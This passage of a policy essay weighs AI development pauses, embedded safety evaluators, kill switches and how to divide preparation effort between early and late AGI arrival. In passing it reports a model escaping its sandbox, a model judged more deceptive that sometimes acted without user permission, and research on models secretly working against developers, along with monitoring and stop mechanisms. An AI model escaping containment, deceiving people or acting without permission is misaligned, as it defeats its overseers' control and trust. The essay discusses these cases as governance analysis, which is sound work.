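A fast takeoff would also make each case go out of date sooner. If writing and reviewing one takes six weeks, and effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, compute grows by about 30% in that time. At four times the recent pace, which was Davidson and Houlden's median guess for the start of a software-driven acceleration, it would almost triple. Unless training waited for the reviewers, they would then be approving an argument about a noticeably weaker system. OpenAI's rule makes training wait, so it also slows development. Competitors would be most tempted to shorten the reviews in a fast takeoff, when the arguments would also be hardest to check.

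### Evaluators already inside

Outside evaluators can help people notice problems sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

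Anthropic has since made an arrangement with METR, and OpenAI has made a quite different one with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. The table compares the two arrangements. Its details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

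| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Limited access to selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which staff the evaluators may talk to |
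| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |

OpenAI also signed up three other assessors. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, but with a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI linked the scheme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, and didn't mention the promise. Mother Jones makes a similar criticism,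 although its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer.

The main argument for arranging access before an emergency is that arranging it takes time. OpenAI took 65 days to get from the promise to the agreements, and Anthropic took about a month to get from its own promise to announcing METR's access. After the July attack, outside investigators had only two days on site at first, and six in total after later visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Evaluators who already knew the company's systems could have started at once.

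Freedom to publish matters as much as access. OpenAI's employees had enough access to see that monitoring was poor, but their warnings stayed inside the company. According to CNA, both companies at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible. Even so, each company chooses its own evaluators, and neither arrangement appears to let them stop a training run, so someone else has to act on any early warning they give.

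### Deciding in advance when to stop

A company that decides in advance when it would halt development can save the time it would otherwise spend arguing about it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes earlier policies in which developers set conditions for halting if their safeguards weren't good enough. Such a commitment takes effect as soon as someone finds that a model meets the conditions.

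But the company can also withdraw the promise. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A threshold with that exception gives the least protection in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to take risks. If competitors shared a threshold, a company that stopped would lose less ground to them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, and OpenAI has called for common capability thresholds.

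A vague promise to stop is also of limited use. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would notice that it was wrong. Evaluators can't check whether a chief executive has changed his mind, so the promise would be more useful if it stated the threshold as a test result, which they could check.

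OpenAI's rules for stopping individual training runs are more specific. In August it set a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes of a monitoring system raising a concern. If the alert suggested a serious security violation, staff were expected to pause the run unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The rule worked poorly when a model escaped its sandbox in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected the escape and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The safety-case guidelines that OpenAI published a week later call for an automatic pause when nobody responds to a priority alert in time. That pause alone might not have helped in September,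 because the reviewer had responded to the alert.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system to stop research jobs more reliably. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the AI model checks this number with Control Room before the model produces any output. Once staff or a monitoring system ends a job, the model can produce nothing more for it, even if the job's code keeps running. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every job.

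OpenAI says it can stop a run within 35 seconds of someone or something giving the order. If it met every target, it could stop a run about an hour after its monitors first raised a concern. In July, nearly all of the delay came before the order, so a faster switch would have made little difference. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not published any independent test of the system or figures on how often it has used it.

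### What a month is worth

Slowing down gives every other preparation more time to work, but how much it helps depends on when it happens. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives three reasons why a month during takeoff may be more valuable than a month before it. Safety researchers can experiment on very capable systems, regulators tend to respond to dangers they can already see, and the public can learn what AI does well and badly by using it. One commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, since some early assumptions about alignment had turned out to be wrong.

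Amodei has come to a similar view. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

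AI's help with research may make a month even more valuable. Under Davidson's rule for converting automation into output, AI that can do half of all research tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8. If safety research benefits as much as other research, a one-month pause at that point would allow as much safety work as two to eight months of work before takeoff. This assumes that companies keep using AI for safety work while they stop making it more capable.

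A month's pause probably becomes less valuable again late in takeoff. One reader of the 2023 argument doubted that people could assess AI once it was smarter than they were. By then, people might also be unable to trust its research. The best time to pause may therefore be when AI can do much of the work but people can still check it.

The usual objection to an early pause is that it builds up a compute overhang. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every two years and developers pause for six months. They would end the pause with 19% more chips. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, using the extra chips at once would make up for about one of the six lost months.

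Software improvements could matter more. If researchers kept finding better algorithms at the usual rate during the pause, and software normally supplies half of all progress, developers would make up another three months. They would regain about four months in total, so the pause would delay AI by only about two months.

| | Only chips accumulate | Chips and software both advance |
|---|---|---|
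| Length of pause before takeoff | 6 months | 6 months |
| Progress regained when it ends | 0.9 months | 3.9 months |
| Net delay | 5.1 months | 2.1 months |
| The pause is worthwhile if a month during takeoff is worth less than | 6.7 earlier months | 1.5 earlier months |

The last row assumes the worst case, in which all the regained progress shortens takeoff. If a month during takeoff is worth ten earlier months, neither pause is worthwhile in that case. The objection is much weaker for a pause during takeoff, because the months gained and lost are worth about the same. Such a pause helps as long as developers regain less time than they gave up.

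People could also reduce the overhang directly by slowing chip production. Another commenter on the 2023 argument thought this might be easier than slowing software, because chips depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and a few participants could hold up everyone else. A pause that also limited software research would need inspectors inside the companies, since outsiders couldn't detect a better algorithm.

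### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped important work several times in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. Another pause, in September, lasted eleven days. Later that month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes acted without the user's permission.

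These decisions show that a leading company can stop expensive training within days of deciding to and restart it later. But the two training pauses add up to only 25 days, and Amodei's extra year or two would be about 15 to 30 times as long. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. It hopes to build later models on the same base as GPT-6.1 Astra, so cancelling the release didn't mean abandoning the research behind it.

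OpenAI also had a visible reason to stop each time, either an incident or a poor test result. If advanced AI arrives early and takeoff is fast, the more dangerous case might be a model that passes its tests while AI research accelerates. The record from 2026 shows no company stopping for long because progress was too fast, although Anthropic's delay of its next training run may be a small step toward that.

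Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, supported Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That might reduce misuse, but it would do little to slow a takeoff driven by AI research inside the companies, and outsiders would know less about what the newest systems could do.

In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a large enough lead over China to manage the danger from authoritarian states. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone, which would remove that danger.

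President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down with the words "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The reaction in China was also hostile, with the state-run *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to keep China out of AI governance and preserve American dominance. In 2023, a commenter on Altman's argument had expected governments to be more cautious than AI companies, but in September 2026 the heads of several American companies asked for a slower pace and Trump refused.

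This leaves a longer slowdown to the companies, at least for now. Amodei thinks they should agree on standards while legislators work on new laws, because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). But he says some useful agreements between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support. The White House has made a little progress with China by taking steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

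A frightened government could come to support a slowdown much faster than it could build the means to enforce one. If it ordered companies to stop training during takeoff, it would need people who could confirm that the companies had obeyed. Evaluators already inside the companies could start checking that day, provided their access agreements let them see the training runs and report what they found.

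## How should effort be divided between early and late scenarios?

Outside evaluators can start work within months, while a treaty on AI may take a decade to negotiate. Both need experienced people, who are scarce, so governments and safety organisations have to decide how many of them should prepare for AGI that arrives within a few years and how many for AGI that arrives much later.

### Hedging and betting

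In his essay for Forethought, Ord separates hedging against early arrival from betting on it. People hedge when they put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. They bet when they act as though AGI will come early. Suppose a government thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years. It is hedging if it devotes 35% of its effort to that possibility, and betting if it devotes 95%, which leaves very little for the 80% chance that AGI comes later.

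Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that a minister who hears that experts don't know when AGI will arrive may feel free to assume whichever date is convenient. The minister might also be tempted to wait until the experts agree, but they probably won't agree until AGI is very close, and by then only crude measures will be left.

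He compares the choice to one facing a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, or it will have wasted the time if the eruption comes late.

People who already work on AI safety may have the opposite problem. Ord thinks they may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. The reader of Ord's essay who saw a pause as the best answer to early AGI thought the community was hedging badly, because too few people were trying to slow AI down. Delaney has suggested measuring how the community divides its effort between different arrival dates. Until someone does, both sides are relying on impressions.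 A count of people wouldn't settle the reader's complaint, though, because it is as much about the kind of work as the amount.

Planning only for the most likely date is a poor way to divide effort. Ord broke down one of Kokotajlo's forecasts, as it stood in March 2026, by US presidential term. It gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A plan made only for the most likely term would have covered about a third of the probability. Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates earlier, so the current term would now get a larger share.

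### Work that pays off slowly

Founding a research field, building an organisation, finishing a PhD and rising through a government department all take years to produce results. Quicker work will usually achieve more over the next three years, but these slower projects can achieve far more over fifteen.

Ord's examples come partly from his own life. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. Hundreds of people now work in that field. But Ord picked these examples after they had succeeded. Many new organisations never grow, so someone starting one today should expect less than these examples suggest.

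The risk of finishing too late is easier to estimate. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and reach enough readers to have much influence. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. To be the better choice, it has to be worth at least 1.25 times as much as a quick project before that discount. At a 50% chance, which is Greenblatt's figure for fully automated AI research, it would have to be worth twice as much.

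Neither hurdle is very high, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time. He accepts that neglect also favours quick work, and says this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing late.

Some projects make sense only if there is enough time before AGI arrives. It is pointless for Europe to try to build an alternative to the American AI companies if AGI is two years away, but Ord says that could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away. He also thinks that mass unemployment could eventually make slowing AI a popular policy, and that national or international projects could replace private companies at the frontier. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* recommends work that would help if AGI took 20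 or 50 years, in addition to work for the next ten.

### Whether early-focused work carries over

Greenblatt thinks work aimed at early AGI usually stays useful if AGI comes late, and seldom does much harm, while work aimed at late AGI seems to him less useful if AGI comes early. If he is right, planners lose less by wrongly expecting early AGI than by wrongly expecting late AGI.

Much of the work could help whether AGI arrives early or late, including methods for understanding what happens inside a model, better safety practices at AI companies and national AI laws. But someone who spends eight years moving from local politics to a national parliament, or several years getting citizenship in a country where the leading companies operate, will probably have achieved little if AGI arrives in four years.

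Some preparation for early AGI can lose its value or do harm if AGI arrives later. A safety technique designed for language models may be useless if a different kind of AI replaces them. U.S. restrictions on selling advanced chips to China may slow China down if AGI comes soon, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it will have had 13 years to do so. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was thinking mainly about shorter timelines.

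He similarly worries about people who compromise their principles to please whoever is in power or whichever company is ahead. By the mid-2030s, other people and companies may matter more, in which case those who compromised will have gained nothing by it.

A reader who disagreed with Greenblatt gave a more serious example. AI companies argue that they should be at the frontier to make AGI safe because it may come soon, and then they push the frontier forward. Another reader replied that these companies would build AGI with or without that argument. If the argument does bring them money or staff they wouldn't otherwise have had, preparing for early arrival in this way makes it more likely.

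Work meant for late arrival can also help if AI arrives early, as long as it starts far enough in advance. People who entered AI governance ten years ago would be useful if AGI came in 2028. Greenblatt's claim is therefore strongest for projects that begin today, and stronger for technical safety research than for foreign policy.

Delaney points out that people can move from early-focused to late-focused work more easily than the other way, because if AGI turns out to be far off, they will have time to make a new plan. He makes an exception for work that has to happen in a long sequence, such as building a community. Suppose such a project takes 12 years and AGI is 15 years away. Someone who first spends five years preparing for early arrival would finish the project two years after AGI arrives.

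### Why an even split isn't even

As described earlier, an early date gets less work simply because it comes first. An example from 2023 shows what correcting this would take. A planner has 500 people and thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. Nobody else is working on the problem. If 2033 passes without AGI, all 500 will spend the next ten years preparing for 2043, a total of 5,000 person-years. To match that for 2033, the planner has to assign everyone to it for the whole first decade. An even split of the first decade would give 2,500 person-years to 2033 and 7,500 to 2043.

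If each doubling of work helps about equally, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, the best plan gives each date a share of the total work equal to its probability, so the shares should be equal only when the dates are equally likely. With even odds, preparing for 2033 should get half of the 10,000 person-years, which is all the work done in the first decade. If 2033 had only a 20% chance, it should get 2,000 person-years, or 40% of that decade's work.

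The same method applies to Ord's forecast. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in five years and otherwise arrives in twelve. Early arrival should then get a fifth of twelve years' work, which is 2.4 years' work. That work has to be done in the first five years, so it should take up 48% of the effort in that period. On these assumptions, this is the right division over the full twelve years, though an outsider who saw only the first five might call it a bet on early arrival.

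The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- The number of workers will probably grow. At 10% a year, the second decade would supply 2.6 times as much work as the first, and 2033 would fall behind even if it got everyone's time until then.
- Donors can save money, but nobody can save working hours. A donor who wants to spend equal sums on the two dates can set aside half for later, or spend more now.
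- Some work is useful for both dates. If most of it carries over, as Greenblatt expects, the choice matters less.
- Some work for the later date multiplies. If one person-year of teaching before 2033 brings in two people who then work for ten years, it adds 20 person-years to the preparations for 2043.

The strongest reason not to have everyone work on the 2033 scenario is that work on late arrival can attract attention and more workers. Cotton-Barratt concluded that late-arrival work is useful mainly for this reason, and that people should design it to attract them.

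### A choice between three plans

The next example combines these considerations in a choice between three plans. Each plan's score is the number of percentage points by which it would lower the risk of catastrophe, and all the scores are invented. A plan's regret is the difference between its score and the best plan's score in the world that turns out to be real.

| Plan | Score if AGI is early | Score if AGI is late | Average if early has a 20% chance | Average at 50% | Average at 80% | Largest regret |
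|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Late only | 0 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Mixed | 3 | 5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the average scores are 2 + 2*p* for the early plan, 6 − 6*p* for the late plan and 5 − 2*p* for the mixed plan. The mixed plan has the highest average when *p* is between 25% and 75%. It also has the smallest maximum regret, because it scores one point less than the best plan whether AI arrives early or late.

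The mixed plan does well because the scores assume diminishing returns. The average of the two specialised plans' scores is 2 in the early world and 4 in the late one. The mixed plan scores one point more in each because the first half of the effort on any problem achieves more than the second half. If returns didn't diminish, the mixed plan would never beat both specialised plans. All three would tie at a probability of 50%, and a specialised plan would win at any other probability.

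In his interview, Ord warns against choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the most impact. He is thinking of people who avoid a long project because they would feel foolish if AI made it pointless. A formal rule that picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret has the same problem in the example. At a 5% chance of early arrival, the late plan averages 5.7 and the mixed plan 4.9, but the rule still picks the mixed plan because it ignores probabilities.

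Regret still shows how much a planner loses by choosing the wrong plan. At Ord's 20%, choosing the mixed plan loses 0.2 points on average. If the true chance is 50%, choosing the late plan loses a full point. A planner who can't decide between 20% and 50% can use the midpoint, 35%, because each plan's average score changes linearly with *p*. At 35%, the mixed plan scores 4.3, the late plan 3.9 and the early plan 2.7.

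If a fast takeoff halves what people's work achieves in the early world, the early plan scores 2 there and the mixed plan scores 1.5. The mixed plan then beats the late plan only if early arrival has at least a 40% chance. If work in the early world is instead 1.5 times as effective because so few people are doing it, the threshold falls to 18%.

| Change in what work achieves in the early world | Multiplier | The mixed plan is best when the chance of early arrival is |
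|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25–75% |
| Fast takeoff halves it | 0.5 | 40–86% |
| Neglect raises it by half | 1.5 | 18–67% |
| Both | 0.75 | 31–80% |
| Neglect raises it by half, and takeoff is fast in 40% of early worlds | 1.2 | 22–71% |

The last row is the most realistic, because early arrival doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. The 40% is Davidson's figure for a low compute requirement. On these figures, the two effects nearly cancel out. With Ord's 20%, the late plan leads the mixed plan by less than 0.1 points, and with Greenblatt's 50%, the mixed plan leads both others by almost a point or more.

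Planners who use a table like this should multiply the scores by ordinary probabilities, because the neglect multiplier already includes the extra leverage of early worlds.

### Who should work on what

The plan to divide effort between early and late scenarios is for a whole community, so its members don't each have to split their time. Ord thinks governments and the safety community should make sure that somebody is preparing for AI to arrive on each plausible date. A person with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, and someone who can achieve something at an AI company this year should continue that work.

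Specialising can increase the total work done on early and late scenarios. Suppose an engineer at an AI company can do 4 units of useful work a year for early arrival or 2 for late arrival, while a student can do 0.5 units for early arrival or 2 for late. If both split the year equally between the two scenarios, together they do 2.25 units for early arrival and 2 for late. If the engineer works only on early arrival and the student only on late, they do 4 units for early arrival and 2 for late, which is 1.75 more units for early arrival with no reduction for late.

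This is why Delaney gives different advice to company staff and school pupils, even when they agree about the probabilities. Age is only a rough guide to a person's best role. A 22-year-old who is already a strong programmer might be able to help at a company now, and a 50-year-old with no technical training might do more by teaching. Citizenship also matters, since some government jobs are open only to citizens. Contacts matter because knowing many officials can help someone act quickly, and knowing many students can help them grow a field.

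In Cotton-Barratt's models, neither work on early scenarios nor work on late ones was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often beat a typical opportunity in the other. Donors can fill any remaining gaps, since they can move money more easily than people can change careers.

If people specialise, they may all choose the same thing without anyone noticing. If a thousand people each conclude that early work is slightly better, all of them will do early work and none will prepare for late scenarios. A reader of Delaney's piece suggested a grid with concrete projects as rows, arrival dates as columns, and a rough estimate of leverage in each box. Comparing the grid with what people actually do would show where the gaps are. Projects that score well in every column would be good choices for anyone very unsure about timelines.

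### If the early warnings prove wrong

People who warn about early AGI may lose credibility they will need later. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early arrival grew too large and sounded too confident, the field would look silly when AGI didn't arrive early, and people would pay less attention to the more likely case of late arrival. He thought the field could guard against this.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes AI taking over its own development in 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-writers meant it as an important illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. Ord expects some people to declare the whole field discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully. Kokotajlo's group now again expects AI to take over AI research during 2027, so the scenario may prove more accurate than seemed likely when Ord wrote.

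Readers of Ord's essay disagreed about whether the writers should have chosen a later year. One argued that the public would remember only that the experts were wrong. Another thought it responsible to warn people about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Both considerations matter, but the damage from a wrong forecast depends on its wording. Most people hear a named year as a deadline and feel they can complain once it passes. Ord prefers wording closer to saying that AGI could come before 2030 and probably will before 2040.

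If public warnings damaged credibility enough to lower the mixed plan's score in the late world from 5 to 4, the mixed plan would beat the late plan only if the chance of early arrival were above 40%, rather than 25%. A fast takeoff that halved the value of early work would raise the threshold by the same amount. Security improvements and written safety plans carry little of this risk to credibility because they don't require anyone to announce a date.

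### When to change the division

Planners will learn more each year about when AGI is likely to arrive, and they should decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise they can hold on to a mistaken forecast, either by postponing a 2028 date one year at a time or by dismissing each sign that AGI will come before 2045.

Suppose a planner in late 2026 is evenly divided between two views. On the fast view, AI has a 70% chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, and on the slow view it has a 10% chance. If it hasn't happened by then, the probability of the fast view falls to 25%:

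**0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25**

If the planner treats the fast view as the early world, the late plan becomes exactly as good as the mixed one.

Evidence could also move the planner toward the early plan. Suppose the chance that AI leads most of the research at two leading companies by the end of 2027 is 60% on the fast view and 15% on the slow one. If this happens, the probability of the fast view rises to 80%, high enough for the early plan to be best. These likelihoods are invented, but writing down real estimates would commit a planner to a response.

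A set of rules might look like this, with the thresholds adjusted to each planner's own forecast:

| Date | What the planner sees | Change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI leads most research at two or more leading companies, and their progress is still speeding up | Move everyone who can help quickly to early arrival, and start nothing that needs more than two years |
| End of 2028 | People still choose and correct most of the research | Put more people into training, new institutions and treaties |
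| End of 2031 | Transformative AI hasn't arrived | Aim most new projects at the late 2030s and after, and keep a smaller group ready for a sudden change |
| Mid-2030s | Larger models and better algorithms still haven't produced extremely powerful AI | Prepare for AI that depends on new ideas |

The 2031 date comes from Ord, who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in the five years ending then. The last row is also based on his views. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he suggests that AGI may need a conceptual breakthrough if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s.

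Fixed dates also help people avoid changing course too often. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could do almost any remote job was once 2027. By March 2026 his median for a roughly similar milestone was 2030, and his group's forecasts have since moved earlier again. Anyone who had left a PhD after the first forecast and returned after the second would have lost years by switching. Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to spend less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

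Planners need to shift effort towards early scenarios faster than they shift it away. Noticing a year late would use up all the time available in a one-year takeoff, but at most a twelfth of the time available for late-scenario work if AGI is twelve years off. Planners could therefore check for signs of acceleration every few months, with people already assigned to switch to early-scenario work if those signs appear, and review the case for longer projects once a year.
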